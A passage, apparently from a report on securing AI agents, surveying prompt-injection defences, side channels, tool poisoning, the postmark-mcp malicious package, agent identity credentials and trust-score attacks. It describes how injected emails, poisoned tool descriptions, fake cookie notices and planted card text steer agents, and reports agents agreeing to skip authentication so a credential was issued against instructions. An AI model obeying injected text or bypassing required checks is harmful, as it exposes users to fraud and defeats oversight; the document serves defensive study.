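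Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, though AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES that Costa and colleagues rejected after reviewing them by hand. In these tests, hiding data added little security once the checks were on, but it let the agent complete more tasks. On the banking tasks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% without checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them.

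The zero deserves some caution because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and a company doesn't know in advance which fields its attackers will use. In one of their examples, a user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transaction by its amount, which was labelled as trusted, and changed the password. But an outsider who sends a payment also chooses the amount. Their policies also didn't check the arguments of tool calls, so they would probably have let attack B through.

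FIDES comes with a proof of a property called explicit secrecy. Take two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Then the publicly visible results must be the same:

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The symbol =ₗ means the two look identical to someone who sees only public data. The proof treats the language model as a fixed function and assumes the labels are correct. It also applies only to a given sequence of steps, so it does not cover what an outsider might learn from the agent's choice of steps.

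*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security for agents that must disclose some information to be useful. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, reveals its user's calendar, so a rule against all disclosure would stop it from doing its job. Dongol compares the agent with a hypothetical twin that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys outside text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't also have learned from the twin. By this standard, tricking the assistant into sending the calendar isn't a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have produced it anyway, but tricking it into adding a password-reset code is.

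Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that removes every tool an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. Such an agent is relatively secure with respect to the contents and order of its messages, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. A computer has checked the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines and include verdicts on 25 small example agents. The result is stronger than any benchmark score, but it doesn't help the accounts assistant much, because a fence would remove the payment tool by the time the assistant read its first invoice. Dongol acknowledges that an agent that can do nothing passes the test. The theory also leaves out injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, which may include those that trigger a payment to a thief.

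A different arrangement lets the agent read everything but keeps outside text away from the checker. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second model judges each tool call from the user's request, the developer's instructions and short summaries of earlier steps. Attacks succeeded in 0.65% of cases, with little loss of useful work. However, all the attacks were hand-written. The decision also still depends on a model's judgement, so AgentVisor has no guarantee comparable to those of CaMeL and FIDES.

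### Leaks through the choice of branch

Suppose suppliers can ask for early payment, and the assistant's program sends a fixed "yes" if the company's bank balance covers the invoice and a fixed "no" if it doesn't. Neither reply contains the balance or any text drawn from confidential data, but each one reveals whether the balance covers the invoice. A dishonest supplier who could choose a new amount each time could find a balance under £1 million to the nearest pound with twenty requests, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million.

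Engineers call such a route a side channel. CaMeL's designers demonstrated side channels against their own system, as Narisetty and colleagues note, and explicit secrecy by definition does not cover them. *SPA* (2026) extends the labels to cover them. It combines labels much as FIDES does, but a value also takes on the labels of any condition that decided whether the program would produce it. The yes or no would then inherit the bank balance's label, and the confidentiality check would stop it.

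This rule would also stop honest replies. Costa and colleagues reject its strictest version because, in practice, an agent that had read anything secret could then not make any call with a publicly visible effect. A company might reasonably let suppliers learn this much and limit how often each of them can ask.

The timing of a message can also leak private information. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact wording of a reply, and the monitor lets one message with that wording through. An injection makes the agent try to send a private value early. If that value happens to match the approved reply, the monitor allows the message, and it arrives one step sooner than it otherwise would. The contents are the same either way, but an attacker who observes when the message arrives learns whether the two match. This leak is very small for most purposes, but larger if the private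 value is one of a few possible codes.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

All of these systems trust the user's words. If the manager copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request, any attacker's text in it is wrongly labelled as trusted from the start, and the privileged model treats it as an instruction. Willison raised this problem with the original pattern in 2023. He thought a model that warned users about suspicious pasting might be useful, since a false alarm there does little harm.

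Missing labels are another weak point. Narisetty and colleagues observe that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability without warning. *APPA* (2026) addresses systems in which only some tools have labels. Any call it allows with partial labels would also be allowed once the developer filled in the rest. It also logs past events, which policies can use to keep, for example, a running total of spending.

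FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, an assumption that tool poisoning breaks. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring the supplier's description and generating a new one from the tool's code, which takes about 26 seconds and costs about a cent per tool. This prevents attackers from simply lying in the description, but they can still plant misleading names in the code. In the paper's tests of that tactic, attacks succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time.

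Labels can also get lost between tasks. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. Suppose the assistant reads attack B's email in March and saves a note that the paper supplier has changed banks. In April it finds the note in its memory, where nothing marks it as a stranger's claim. MemLineage attaches the label to the stored note, so its outside origin is still recorded in later sessions.

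Better evidence of who wrote a document could justify giving it a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature from a known maintainer might be such evidence. In attack C, this would help the criminals, because they can sign as the supplier.

### When the next step depends on the text

Like Conseca, CaMeL has trouble with requests such as "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", because the steps to take are in the suppliers' emails. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, and classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks this way but only 5% of its office tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES fails most of these by design.

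As a compromise, FIDES lets the planner ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question or one with a short list of possible answers, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email". A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so it has no room for a hidden instruction. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text but reject a sentence. But even a yes or no can matter a great deal if the question is "Does this invoice match our order?" Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their security results don't cover it.

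*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tool use by the quarantined model. A sub-agent that has read hostile text may still call tools, as long as the labels permit each call. For example, it could look up a supplier's delivery date but not make a payment. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, this approach completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL with policies on.

Nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input influenced its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a system must therefore give the output the labels of everything the model read, so one hostile email among twenty honest ones can cause the whole output to be labelled untrusted. Splitting the work between agents helps to limit this problem. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving the sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce how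 much useful work the labels block, although its analysis models the arrangement of agents without running a language model. The separate payment agent described earlier fits this approach. However, adding agents also creates more places where hostile text can pass between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines CaMeL in systems where an instruction planted in a database travels from one agent to the next.

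### Agents that use a screen

An agent that works with mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that most of what can appear at a given step is predictable, so a model can plan without seeing the screen. The privileged model writes a program with a branch for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page, a browser that is already open, or a missed click. When the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, another model call answers yes or no to whether the expected situation holds, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

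These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues tested them on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in ordinary desktop software, and report that the protected agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. It solved 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt it solved 31, or 28%, so a user with one attempt would lose most of what the unprotected agent could do. However, Foerster and colleagues find that the quality of the planning model matters most, and planning models have improved since.

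The protection also covers less than it does for the accounts assistant. An attacker can't add a step to the program, but can put a fake cookie notice on a web page so that the program takes its branch for closing notices and clicks through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two defences, comparing the picture of the page with its underlying code and asking an independent model to confirm what was on the screen, and their attacks could get past both. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the tool only clicks at a given point, and the same click might close a notice or delete a file.

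### False facts in the answer

The manager may want only a summary of what the company owes. An email can cause the quarantined model to leave out an invoice, misstate a total or return nothing. No label rule prevents this, because the summary goes to someone allowed to read it and no other action follows. Costa and colleagues exclude these attacks from their count of successful injections, which is one reason that count is zero. A stricter policy could require every value in the answer to be trusted, but then no agent could summarise an email from outside.

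The labels could still help the person reading the answer. A system that already records each value's source could print that source beside the figure, so the manager sees which amounts come from the company's ledger and which come from an email.

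## How can agents and tools from strangers be identified?

A company's token service can issue tokens only to agents that the company runs or has registered. But the accounts assistant will also deal with agents and tools from outside the company. A new supplier's billing agent might contact it about an invoice, or it might need a currency converter that a developer abroad offers online. These have no account with the company, and the two sides share no login server that could confirm each one's identity to the other.

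The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left this case for later in the concept paper it published in February. In *Re*, a response to NIST that names an AI agent as its main author, astral100 (2026) objects that agents from different organisations already deal with each other on open social networks. Two web standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, could help these agents identify each other.

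### Identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID), such as did:web:papersupplier.example, lets its holder prove control of it with a cryptographic key, without a single central registry. The middle part, "web", specifies how software finds the DID document, a public file containing the holder's public keys. The holder keeps the matching private key secret and signs messages with it. Some DID documents are stored on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations run together so that none of them can quietly rewrite it. Others, including the one in this example, are stored on an ordinary web server.

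Anyone can create any number of DIDs, so a DID alone is no evidence that its holder really sells paper. That evidence has to come from a verifiable credential, a signed statement by an issuer about a holder that anyone with the issuer's public key can check. Suppose the paper supplier wants its customers to be able to check its account number:

1. The supplier generates a key pair, creates a DID from it and publishes the DID document.
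2. The supplier asks its bank for a credential. The bank confirms that the supplier owns the account, then signs a statement that links the DID, the supplier's registered name and the account number until a certain date.
3. The supplier stores the credential in a digital wallet, a program that looks after its keys and credentials.
4. When the supplier sends an invoice, the customer's checking software replies with a fresh random number.
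5. The wallet signs the credential together with this number and returns the result, which engineers call a presentation.
6. The checking software fetches both DID documents and uses the keys in them to check the supplier's signature and the bank's. It also checks the random number and the expiry date, and whether the bank has revoked the credential.

If *c* is the bank's statement and *n* is the random number, the supplier sends

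credential = (c, Sign(bank's private key, c))

presentation = (credential, n, Sign(supplier's private key, (credential, n)))

The bank's signature prevents anyone from changing the account number. The supplier's signature proves control of the DID, because someone who had only copied the credential or recorded an earlier presentation couldn't sign a new *n*. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of exchange between two agents that have never met.

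The bank doesn't take part in step 6, so it needs another way to cancel a credential. It can publish a long list with one bit for each credential it has issued, and revoke a credential by changing its bit from 0 to 1. The customer downloads the whole list, so the bank doesn't learn which supplier the customer is checking. SpruceID, which sells credential software, supports such lists for this reason in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), another response to NIST.

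### A stolen key defeats the credential

In attack B, the thief replaces the account number on a genuine invoice. To pass the check, the thief would need a bank's signed statement linking the new account to the supplier's DID, and no honest bank would issue one. The thief may have a genuine credential linking their own account to their own DID, but this doesn't help if the company already has the supplier's DID on record. A new supplier is harder to verify because the company has only the registered name to check, and a fraudster can register a company with a similar name.

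The check is also useless if the company treats it as optional, because the assistant could ask for a credential, accept an excuse instead and pay anyway. The payment gateway therefore has to block the payment when no credential is provided.

The criminals in attack C have the supplier's mailbox and signing key, so they can answer the random number correctly. They still need a credential for an account they control. If the supplier signs its own account details, which is simpler than involving a bank, the criminals can create that credential with the stolen key. A bank-issued credential makes the fraud harder, but they may be able to get one if the bank relies on proof of the DID and an email from the supplier's address. Every check at the paying company would then succeed.

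A stolen key may also give the thief control of the identifier itself. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, whoever holds an authorised private key can update the DID document, so a thief could potentially replace the keys and lock the supplier out. The AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky, reduces this danger by giving each account one kind of key for signing messages and another for changing the account's keys. A supplier that stored the second kind offline could recover its DID after the theft, but not any payments that customers had already made.

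### Honest credentials, misleading agents

An agent may have a valid credential and still not do what it claims. Xu and colleagues point out that credentials are usually static, while an agent's abilities and workload change. They cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent exaggerates its abilities and attracts most of the tasks without faking its identity. AgentDID therefore adds a second challenge, in which the agent must show evidence of its current condition before another agent gives it work.

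Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an owner could register a valid DID, earn a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. Signature checks would miss the replacement because the keys don't change. They propose adding a fingerprint of the model to the agent's identity and comparing its behaviour over time with an expected pattern. They prove that this detects tampering under their assumptions, but a real behaviour check would have to distinguish a malicious replacement from an ordinary software update. It would also have trouble detecting a model that misbehaved once, on a large payment, after months of good conduct.

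### A prototype with the model in charge

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system built to test these standards with real language models. The system has two organisations that use different agent frameworks and have two agents each. The DID documents are on a public test ledger that the Province of British Columbia operates.

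Each new agent starts with a basic credential, which confirms only that it belongs to its organisation. It presents this to an agent in the same organisation that issues credentials, and the two authenticate each other. The issuer then gives the new agent a richer credential, which can describe its role, abilities or permissions. The new agent can present this credential to an agent from another organisation, which checks it and presents its own. The second organisation has to trust the first one's issuer, but it doesn't need to contact that issuer during the exchange.

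Ordinary software created and checked the signatures, since a language model can't do this reliably. But the researchers left the order of the steps to the models, which had written instructions on when to request, present and verify a credential. They wanted the models to be able to adapt the procedure to the situation and judge claims written in ordinary prose.

The cryptography worked, and two agents from different organisations could authenticate each other. With GPT-4.1, this exchange succeeded in nearly all runs. The same model also did well at authentication and issuing within one organisation, but often failed at these steps in the other, despite largely identical instructions. The researchers ran each of the two internal procedures 100 times per model and the exchange between organisations 10 times.

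The failures were mostly clerical. Agents asked again for data they had already received, or waited indefinitely after a successful check. Some models omitted or misspelled a field while copying a credential, which made its signature invalid. The agents spent nearly all of the total time waiting for the models, and less than 1% of it looking up the DIDs and running the cryptography.

In a more worrying failure, an agent failed to prove its identity, and the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough. The issuer then issued a credential, against its written instructions. This happened once in more than 800 runs, but nobody was attacking the system, and an attacker would try to bring about this kind of agreement.

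Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn against concluding that models can never run security procedures, since the results depend heavily on this one implementation. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably copy a credential without spelling mistakes. But a procedure that two agents can agree to skip doesn't meet Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that no program can get round the check. The researchers plan to have ordinary software pass the credentials along. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret claims written in prose.

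The last of these jobs adds a risk, because a credential may contain free text and a signature only shows who signed it. If an issuer is dishonest or careless, a planted instruction can reach the model inside a valid credential.

### Signed descriptions of agents

Agents also need to find each other and learn what the others can do. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its abilities, its network address and how to log in. Other agents read the card before they send that agent any work.

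*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use false agent cards, both identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address, so that work and data go to the attacker. In the other, the attacker puts instructions in the card's descriptions, which are then read by the model of the agent that receives the card.

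Version 1.0 of the protocol, released in March 2026, specifies how to sign a card. The publisher's software first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. It then signs those bytes. The receiving software puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If an attacker changes one character of the network address on the card, the signature no longer matches.

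The attacker can still sign the altered card with a different key, which works on software that accepts any valid signature, or remove the signature, which works on software that accepts unsigned cards. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for one agent framework, describes signing and checking as separate options that a developer must turn on. Under the protocol, publishers may sign their cards and clients should check any signatures they find, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator still has to decide which signers to accept. Ghumare likewise distinguishes between whether a card is intact and whether the organisation should be given the work.

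A registry could help with that decision by recording which organisation owns which key. A2A has no standard registry, so an agent must already know another agent's web address or look it up in a catalogue that somebody maintains. astral100 describes a modest alternative from developers on the AT Protocol. An agent publishes a record that names its operator, and the operator publishes a matching record that names the agent. Other parties accept the link only if both records exist, and either side can end it by deleting its own record. A fraudster's agent could claim to belong to the paper supplier, but the supplier would never publish the matching record.

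### Pinning a tool's description

MCP leaves a similar gap for tools. A server can send an honest description on Monday, when someone at the company reviews it, and a poisoned one on Tuesday. Pinning lets the company notice the change. When a person approves the currency converter, the harness computes a short fingerprint *h* of its description *d* and stores it:

h = SHA-256(standard form of d)

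SHA-256 is a common function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. Each time the harness connects, it recomputes the fingerprint. If the result differs from *h*, the harness hides the tool from the model until somebody has looked at the new description.

The fingerprint should cover the tool's name and the format for calling it as well as the written description, since a new field called "customer details" could cause a leak on its own. Pinning flags a corrected spelling as well as a harmful change, so a company with hundreds of tools might get many requests for review and start approving them without reading them. It also doesn't detect a description that was dishonest from the start, and it doesn't cover what the tool returns.

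TRUSTDESC, the system from Ye and colleagues that writes a new description from a tool's code, deals with the first description. It works in three stages:

1. It extracts the code that the tool can actually run and removes the rest. One charting tool contained code for changing the style of a chart, for example, but no call to the tool could ever reach it.
2. A language model describes what remains. Before this, the system deletes the programmer's comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words such as "best".
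3. An agent tries out the claims in the description, and the system deletes those that turn out to be false.

Ye and colleagues tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks with 52 real MCP tools. The agent completed 87.7% of the tasks with the new descriptions and 84.1% with the developers' descriptions. Many of the developers' descriptions were poor, and seven of the tools had no explanation of the values they needed. The researchers also compared the texts by hand for seven published examples of tool poisoning. They found none of the harmful or misleading phrases in the new descriptions, but they did not run the attacks.

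The attack success rates given earlier for misleading names in the code are less alarming than they look, because the agent was choosing between two copies of a tool that did the same thing. Chance would give about 50%, and the automated attacker did not improve over 15 rounds. It is more concerning that when the researchers removed a tool's security checks, the agent still chose the weaker copy over the original 41.6% of the time.

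TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it can't describe a tool that runs only on somebody else's server. It also assumes that the code is not malicious, and leaves detecting malicious code to malware scanners.

### The postmark-mcp update

The package postmark-mcp, shared on the public code registry npm, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service for companies. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that it was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Koi reports that the package's developer used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put the outside address in the BCC field of every email.

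The developer was a known publisher but was not Postmark. Postmark had never released an MCP server on npm, and it describes the package as an impersonation. According to Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public project and used the same name.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations used the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* counts just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. If both download figures are right, most downloads came within about a week, so the package's record of fifteen good versions may have been much shorter than it sounds. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious software, went online on 26 September. The developer deleted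 the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

| Check | What it would have found in version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|
| The developer's own signature | Nothing wrong, because he released the update himself |
| A pinned tool description | Probably nothing, since Koi reports no change except the added line |
| A pinned copy of the code | A change, which would have held back the update until someone reviewed it |
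| A credential from Postmark for its official tools | No such credential, in this version or any earlier one |

The gateway that checks the assistant's tool calls would have missed it too, because the assistant would have asked to send an ordinary email to an ordinary recipient, and the package added the hidden copy afterwards. A network rule that let the tool contact only Postmark would not have helped either if the copies went out through Postmark, as seems likely. A company could have caught them by checking the recipients of outgoing messages at the mail service.

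Pinned code is the most practical of these defences, but a company that holds back every update also holds back security fixes, and one added line is easy to miss in a large update. A credential from Postmark would have exposed the impersonation, but only to customers who knew to expect one. Neither defence would help much if an employee or intruder used Postmark's real keys to release a harmful update and the reviewers missed it.

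### Extending company logins or starting with DIDs

NIST's concept paper builds on standards that companies already use for logins and for identifying programs, including OAuth and SPIFFE. SpruceID and astral100 both want NIST to include decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials from the start. Neither is neutral, since SpruceID sells such systems and the AI agent behind astral100's response has its own DID.

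The existing standards are easier to deploy because companies already run OAuth servers, their staff know how to repair them, and MCP's authorisation rules depend on OAuth. To use credentials, a company needs wallets, revocation lists and agreement on whose signatures count. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who should choose the trustworthy issuers or what law would apply to them. They suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which already provides official lists of trusted issuers for people and companies.

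SpruceID replies that OAuth is awkward between organisations because a person may have to approve each new connection. It also finds that OAuth and SPIFFE don't fully support permissions that an agent can carry between organisations, or checks that work without contacting the issuer. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration can't suit agents that people copy and retire at machine speed, but SPIFFE already issues certificates to short-lived programs automatically. Their stronger argument is that two organisations that distrust each other may have no registrar in common. They still regard SPIFFE as a complement that could run underneath their own system.

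Credentials have a privacy advantage over OAuth. An OAuth server can record every service for which an agent requests a token, whereas a bank that has issued a credential needn't learn where the supplier shows it. Some formats also let the holder reveal one fact and hide the rest, so the supplier could prove its account number without showing its balance or address. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft that a later one has replaced, proposed a way to do this for A2A agents. But a permanent DID can harm privacy, because customers can compare records and see that they dealt with the same agent. An agent can avoid this by using a different DID with each partner, as SpruceID's software allows, but then it can't easily carry a good reputation from one partner to the next.

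Revocation is simpler with a central server. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel the stolen Drift tokens themselves, without asking hundreds of customers to act. A bank that revokes a credential depends on every verifier to download a recent revocation list. If a company downloads the list once a day, criminals may be able to use a revoked credential there for most of a day. Downloading the list before each large payment would shorten that time, but the check would no longer work offline, which was one of the reasons for choosing credentials.

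The strongest case for DIDs is that they can reduce dependence on one vendor. An agent whose identity belongs to a cloud provider's login system may lose it when its owner changes provider. According to astral100, an agent on the AT Protocol can move to a different host and keep its DID, name and data. More than 40 autonomous agents have such identities there, which shows that the system works but is little evidence of how it would handle millions of payments. The choice of DID method also matters. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that one agent protocol stores its DID documents on centrally managed web servers, so the owner again depends on whoever runs the server.

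Both responses leave room for OAuth. SpruceID wants credentials to "augment (not replace)" existing login systems, and astral100 suggests that an agent could use OAuth inside its company and a DID outside. SpruceID also proposes that NIST build a demonstration in which an agent works across several organisations, and compare the two approaches on security, scale and running costs. Until someone makes that comparison, the accounts assistant's owner has good reason to keep OAuth and SPIFFE for its own agents. The owner could begin by accepting outside credentials for one purpose, such as account numbers, and only from banks it has chosen.

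## What is a trust graph, and what can it tell an agent?

A bank's credential can confirm that a supplier owns an account, if the company has chosen to rely on that bank. But the accounts assistant will also meet parties that no such issuer covers, such as the lone developer who offers a currency converter. People usually decide whether to trust such a party by asking around. If several colleagues have used the developer's software for years, that is some reason to trust the developer.

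A trust graph puts such answers into a form that software can use. The term, or something close to it, covers four different things:

| | What a link records | What the graph is for |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching graph | One party has signed a statement about another | Checking that a stranger is a real person whom others know |
| Reputation score | One party has had good dealings with another | Ranking parties by the opinions of the rest |
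| Reach map | One program can call another or send it text | Working out what a hijacked program could damage |
| Message graph | One agent has sent a message to another | Finding a compromised agent inside a system |

### Vouching between people who have met

Vouching graphs are older than AI agents. Users of the encryption program PGP each had a public key, but other users couldn't always tell whose key it was. To solve this, they held key-signing parties. Windley's *Establishing First Person Digital Trust* (2025) imagines one at a 2007 programming conference, where a dozen people walk around with printed sheets of code. If Alice checks that a key belongs to Bob, she signs it, and anyone who trusts her judgement can accept it as his.

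The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, still work this way. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a newcomer needs signatures from two other kernel developers, and one staff member manages all the keys by hand. The graph must also be public, so anyone can see who knows whom.

The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel and hundreds of other open-source projects, wants stronger proof of who developers are because of an attack on XZ, a widely used Linux utility. An attacker used a fake identity to spend two years earning the right to maintain the software, then planted a back door in it. A Microsoft developer noticed the back door before most systems had installed the affected version. In October 2024 the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with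 real relationships, without a central identity database.

Two standards bodies, Trust over IP and the Decentralized Identity Foundation, launched the Decentralized Trust Graph Working Group in September 2025, as LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups* reports. The group is writing standards for a design that the First Person Project promotes. The design combines two kinds of credential:

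- A **personhood credential** confirms that its holder is a real person. A community such as a university or a professional association issues exactly one to each member.
- A **verifiable relationship credential** confirms that two parties know each other. Each of them signs one for the other.

Drummond Reed, one of the group's chairs, explained the exchange in a talk recorded in W3C's *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-20* (2026):

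1. Alice shows Bob a code on her phone, and he scans it with his wallet.
2. Bob's wallet creates a DID for use with Alice alone and sends it to her. Her wallet does the same for him, which gives them a private channel.
3. Bob's wallet signs a short statement containing both DIDs and the date. Alice's wallet checks it and returns a matching statement.

Each person keeps their own part of the graph, and nobody holds the whole. To use the graph, Alice can present a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, she could prove that she has relationships with at least three kernel developers without naming them. Reed described this as one of the remaining hard problems.

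Relationship credentials are free to make, so one person could create a thousand DIDs and have them vouch for one another. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The working group addresses this by counting a relationship only if both sides prove that they hold personhood credentials. Alice and Bob can then add only one relationship to a community's graph, however many DIDs they create.

This rule makes the issuer the weak point, because a careless or bribed community could issue credentials for people who don't exist. The limit applies only within one community, too. Reed expects an average person to hold perhaps a dozen personhood credentials, so a project that accepted a dozen issuers might count one person twelve times unless it could link that person's credentials.

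The design probably wouldn't have stopped the XZ attack. It would have made it harder to invent a developer, but LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was probably responsible, and a state that can wait two years can also assign a real employee to the job. That employee would have a genuine personhood credential and would earn genuine vouches through useful work.

Communities can also issue ordinary membership credentials and join together so that a kernel developer's membership counts at another project. OpenVTC's *The Decentralized Trust Graph (DTG)* adds endorsements of a person's skills and statements from witnesses that a relationship is genuine. Someone judging an unknown contributor would follow these links and decide how much weight to give them. Reed stressed that the graph is not itself a reputation system, and the group proposes no global score.

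An AI agent can take part in the same exchange. It gets its own DID and a relationship credential that ties it to the person or company that controls it. Reed said this design doesn't cover delegation, which determines what the agent may do on their behalf.

### What people have used so far

The largest trial that LF Decentralized Trust describes took place in February 2026 at a one-day conference in California, where 200 people tried a phone app made by the company Affinidi. They formed more than 650 connections with one another, or about six and a half per person, and more than 250 with AI agents. The trial showed that ordinary phones can handle the exchange in a crowded room, but it did not test the app against people trying to create false identities.

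That month, Affinidi's chief executive and a member of the working group also released code they had written for the credentials and for running a trust community. A third package, OpenVTC, is meant to make the system easy for open-source projects to install. In April, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab launched Keyring, an open-source wallet that can issue relationship credentials. Biometric Update's *Harvard, Linux Foundation launch open-source wallet for selective data sharing* calls the idea that several such relationships could prove personhood "still a hypothesis". A product leader at the lab told The Harvard Gazette that companies and governments have little incentive to join because many of them profit from holding people's data.

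Much of the rest was still at the planning stage in early 2026. ToIP's *Decentralized Trust Graph Working Group* set targets of February for a public draft of the credential formats, June for the exchange protocols and October for a guide to wallets. LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version for the kernel ready for maintainers to review on 8 October. Replacing the PGP keys would come later.

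The plan is to a large extent the thirty-year-old PGP web of trust, as a reader suggested when kernellogger, an account on the kernel developers' social network, posted it. The new design keeps relationships private, lets people change keys without meeting again and limits fake members, but it still requires someone who knows Bob to be willing to sign for him.

### EigenTrust on four nodes

A company with thousands of possible partners can't follow every link by hand, so it may want a trust score for each partner. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published the best-known method for calculating such scores, EigenTrust, in 2003. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members sent out corrupted files. In EigenTrust, a good opinion counts for more when it comes from a party with a high score.

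Suppose four businesses have agents that record their good dealings with one another. Each business divides one unit of trust among the others:

| Trust given by | To the bank | To the paper supplier | To the courier | To the printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Paper supplier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Courier | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Printer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accounts assistant's company already knows the bank, so it makes the bank a pre-trusted node. Let cᵢⱼ be the trust that business *i* gives to business *j*, and let pⱼ be 1 for the bank and 0 for the others. In each round, the score tⱼ of every business becomes

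tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

where the scores on the right come from the previous round. With *a* at 0.2, each business passes on 80% of its score along its links, and the other 20% goes back to the bank. The whole score starts at the bank and settles after a number of rounds:

| | Bank | Paper supplier | Courier | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
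| Round 2 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Round 3 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Final | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The courier ranks above the paper supplier because two businesses, including the bank, trust it. The scores are shares of a fixed total, so the printer's 0.12 does not mean it is honest 12% of the time.

A criminal could create three false businesses that trust only one another. Without a pre-trusted node, the company might give all seven businesses an equal score at the start and set *a* to zero. The false businesses would never pass any of their score to outsiders, so they would keep three sevenths of the total, or 43%. With 96 false businesses, the criminal would hold 96%. But if the score starts at the bank, the false businesses get none of it, however many there are, because score moves only along links and no link leads to them.

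The criminal therefore needs an honest business to make a mistake. Suppose the printer, after a few good deals, gives half its trust to one of the false businesses. Let *w* be that half. When the scores settle, the false group's total *S* is

S = ((1 − a) / a) × w × t(printer) = 4 × 0.5 × 0.097 ≈ 0.19

With a pre-trusted node, an attacker gains nothing by creating more false identities, because their number doesn't appear in this formula. But 19% is still a lot to gain from one mistake. If the other false businesses give all their trust to the one that fooled the printer, and it divides its own trust among them, it ends up with 0.107, more than the honest printer's 0.097.

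The company could raise *a* to 0.5, which would cut the false group's share to about 2.7%. But the bank would then hold 57% of the total, and an honest business several links away would score almost nothing. The company also has to choose its pre-trusted nodes well, because a criminal who controls one gets a large score every round.

### What one hijacked node can reach

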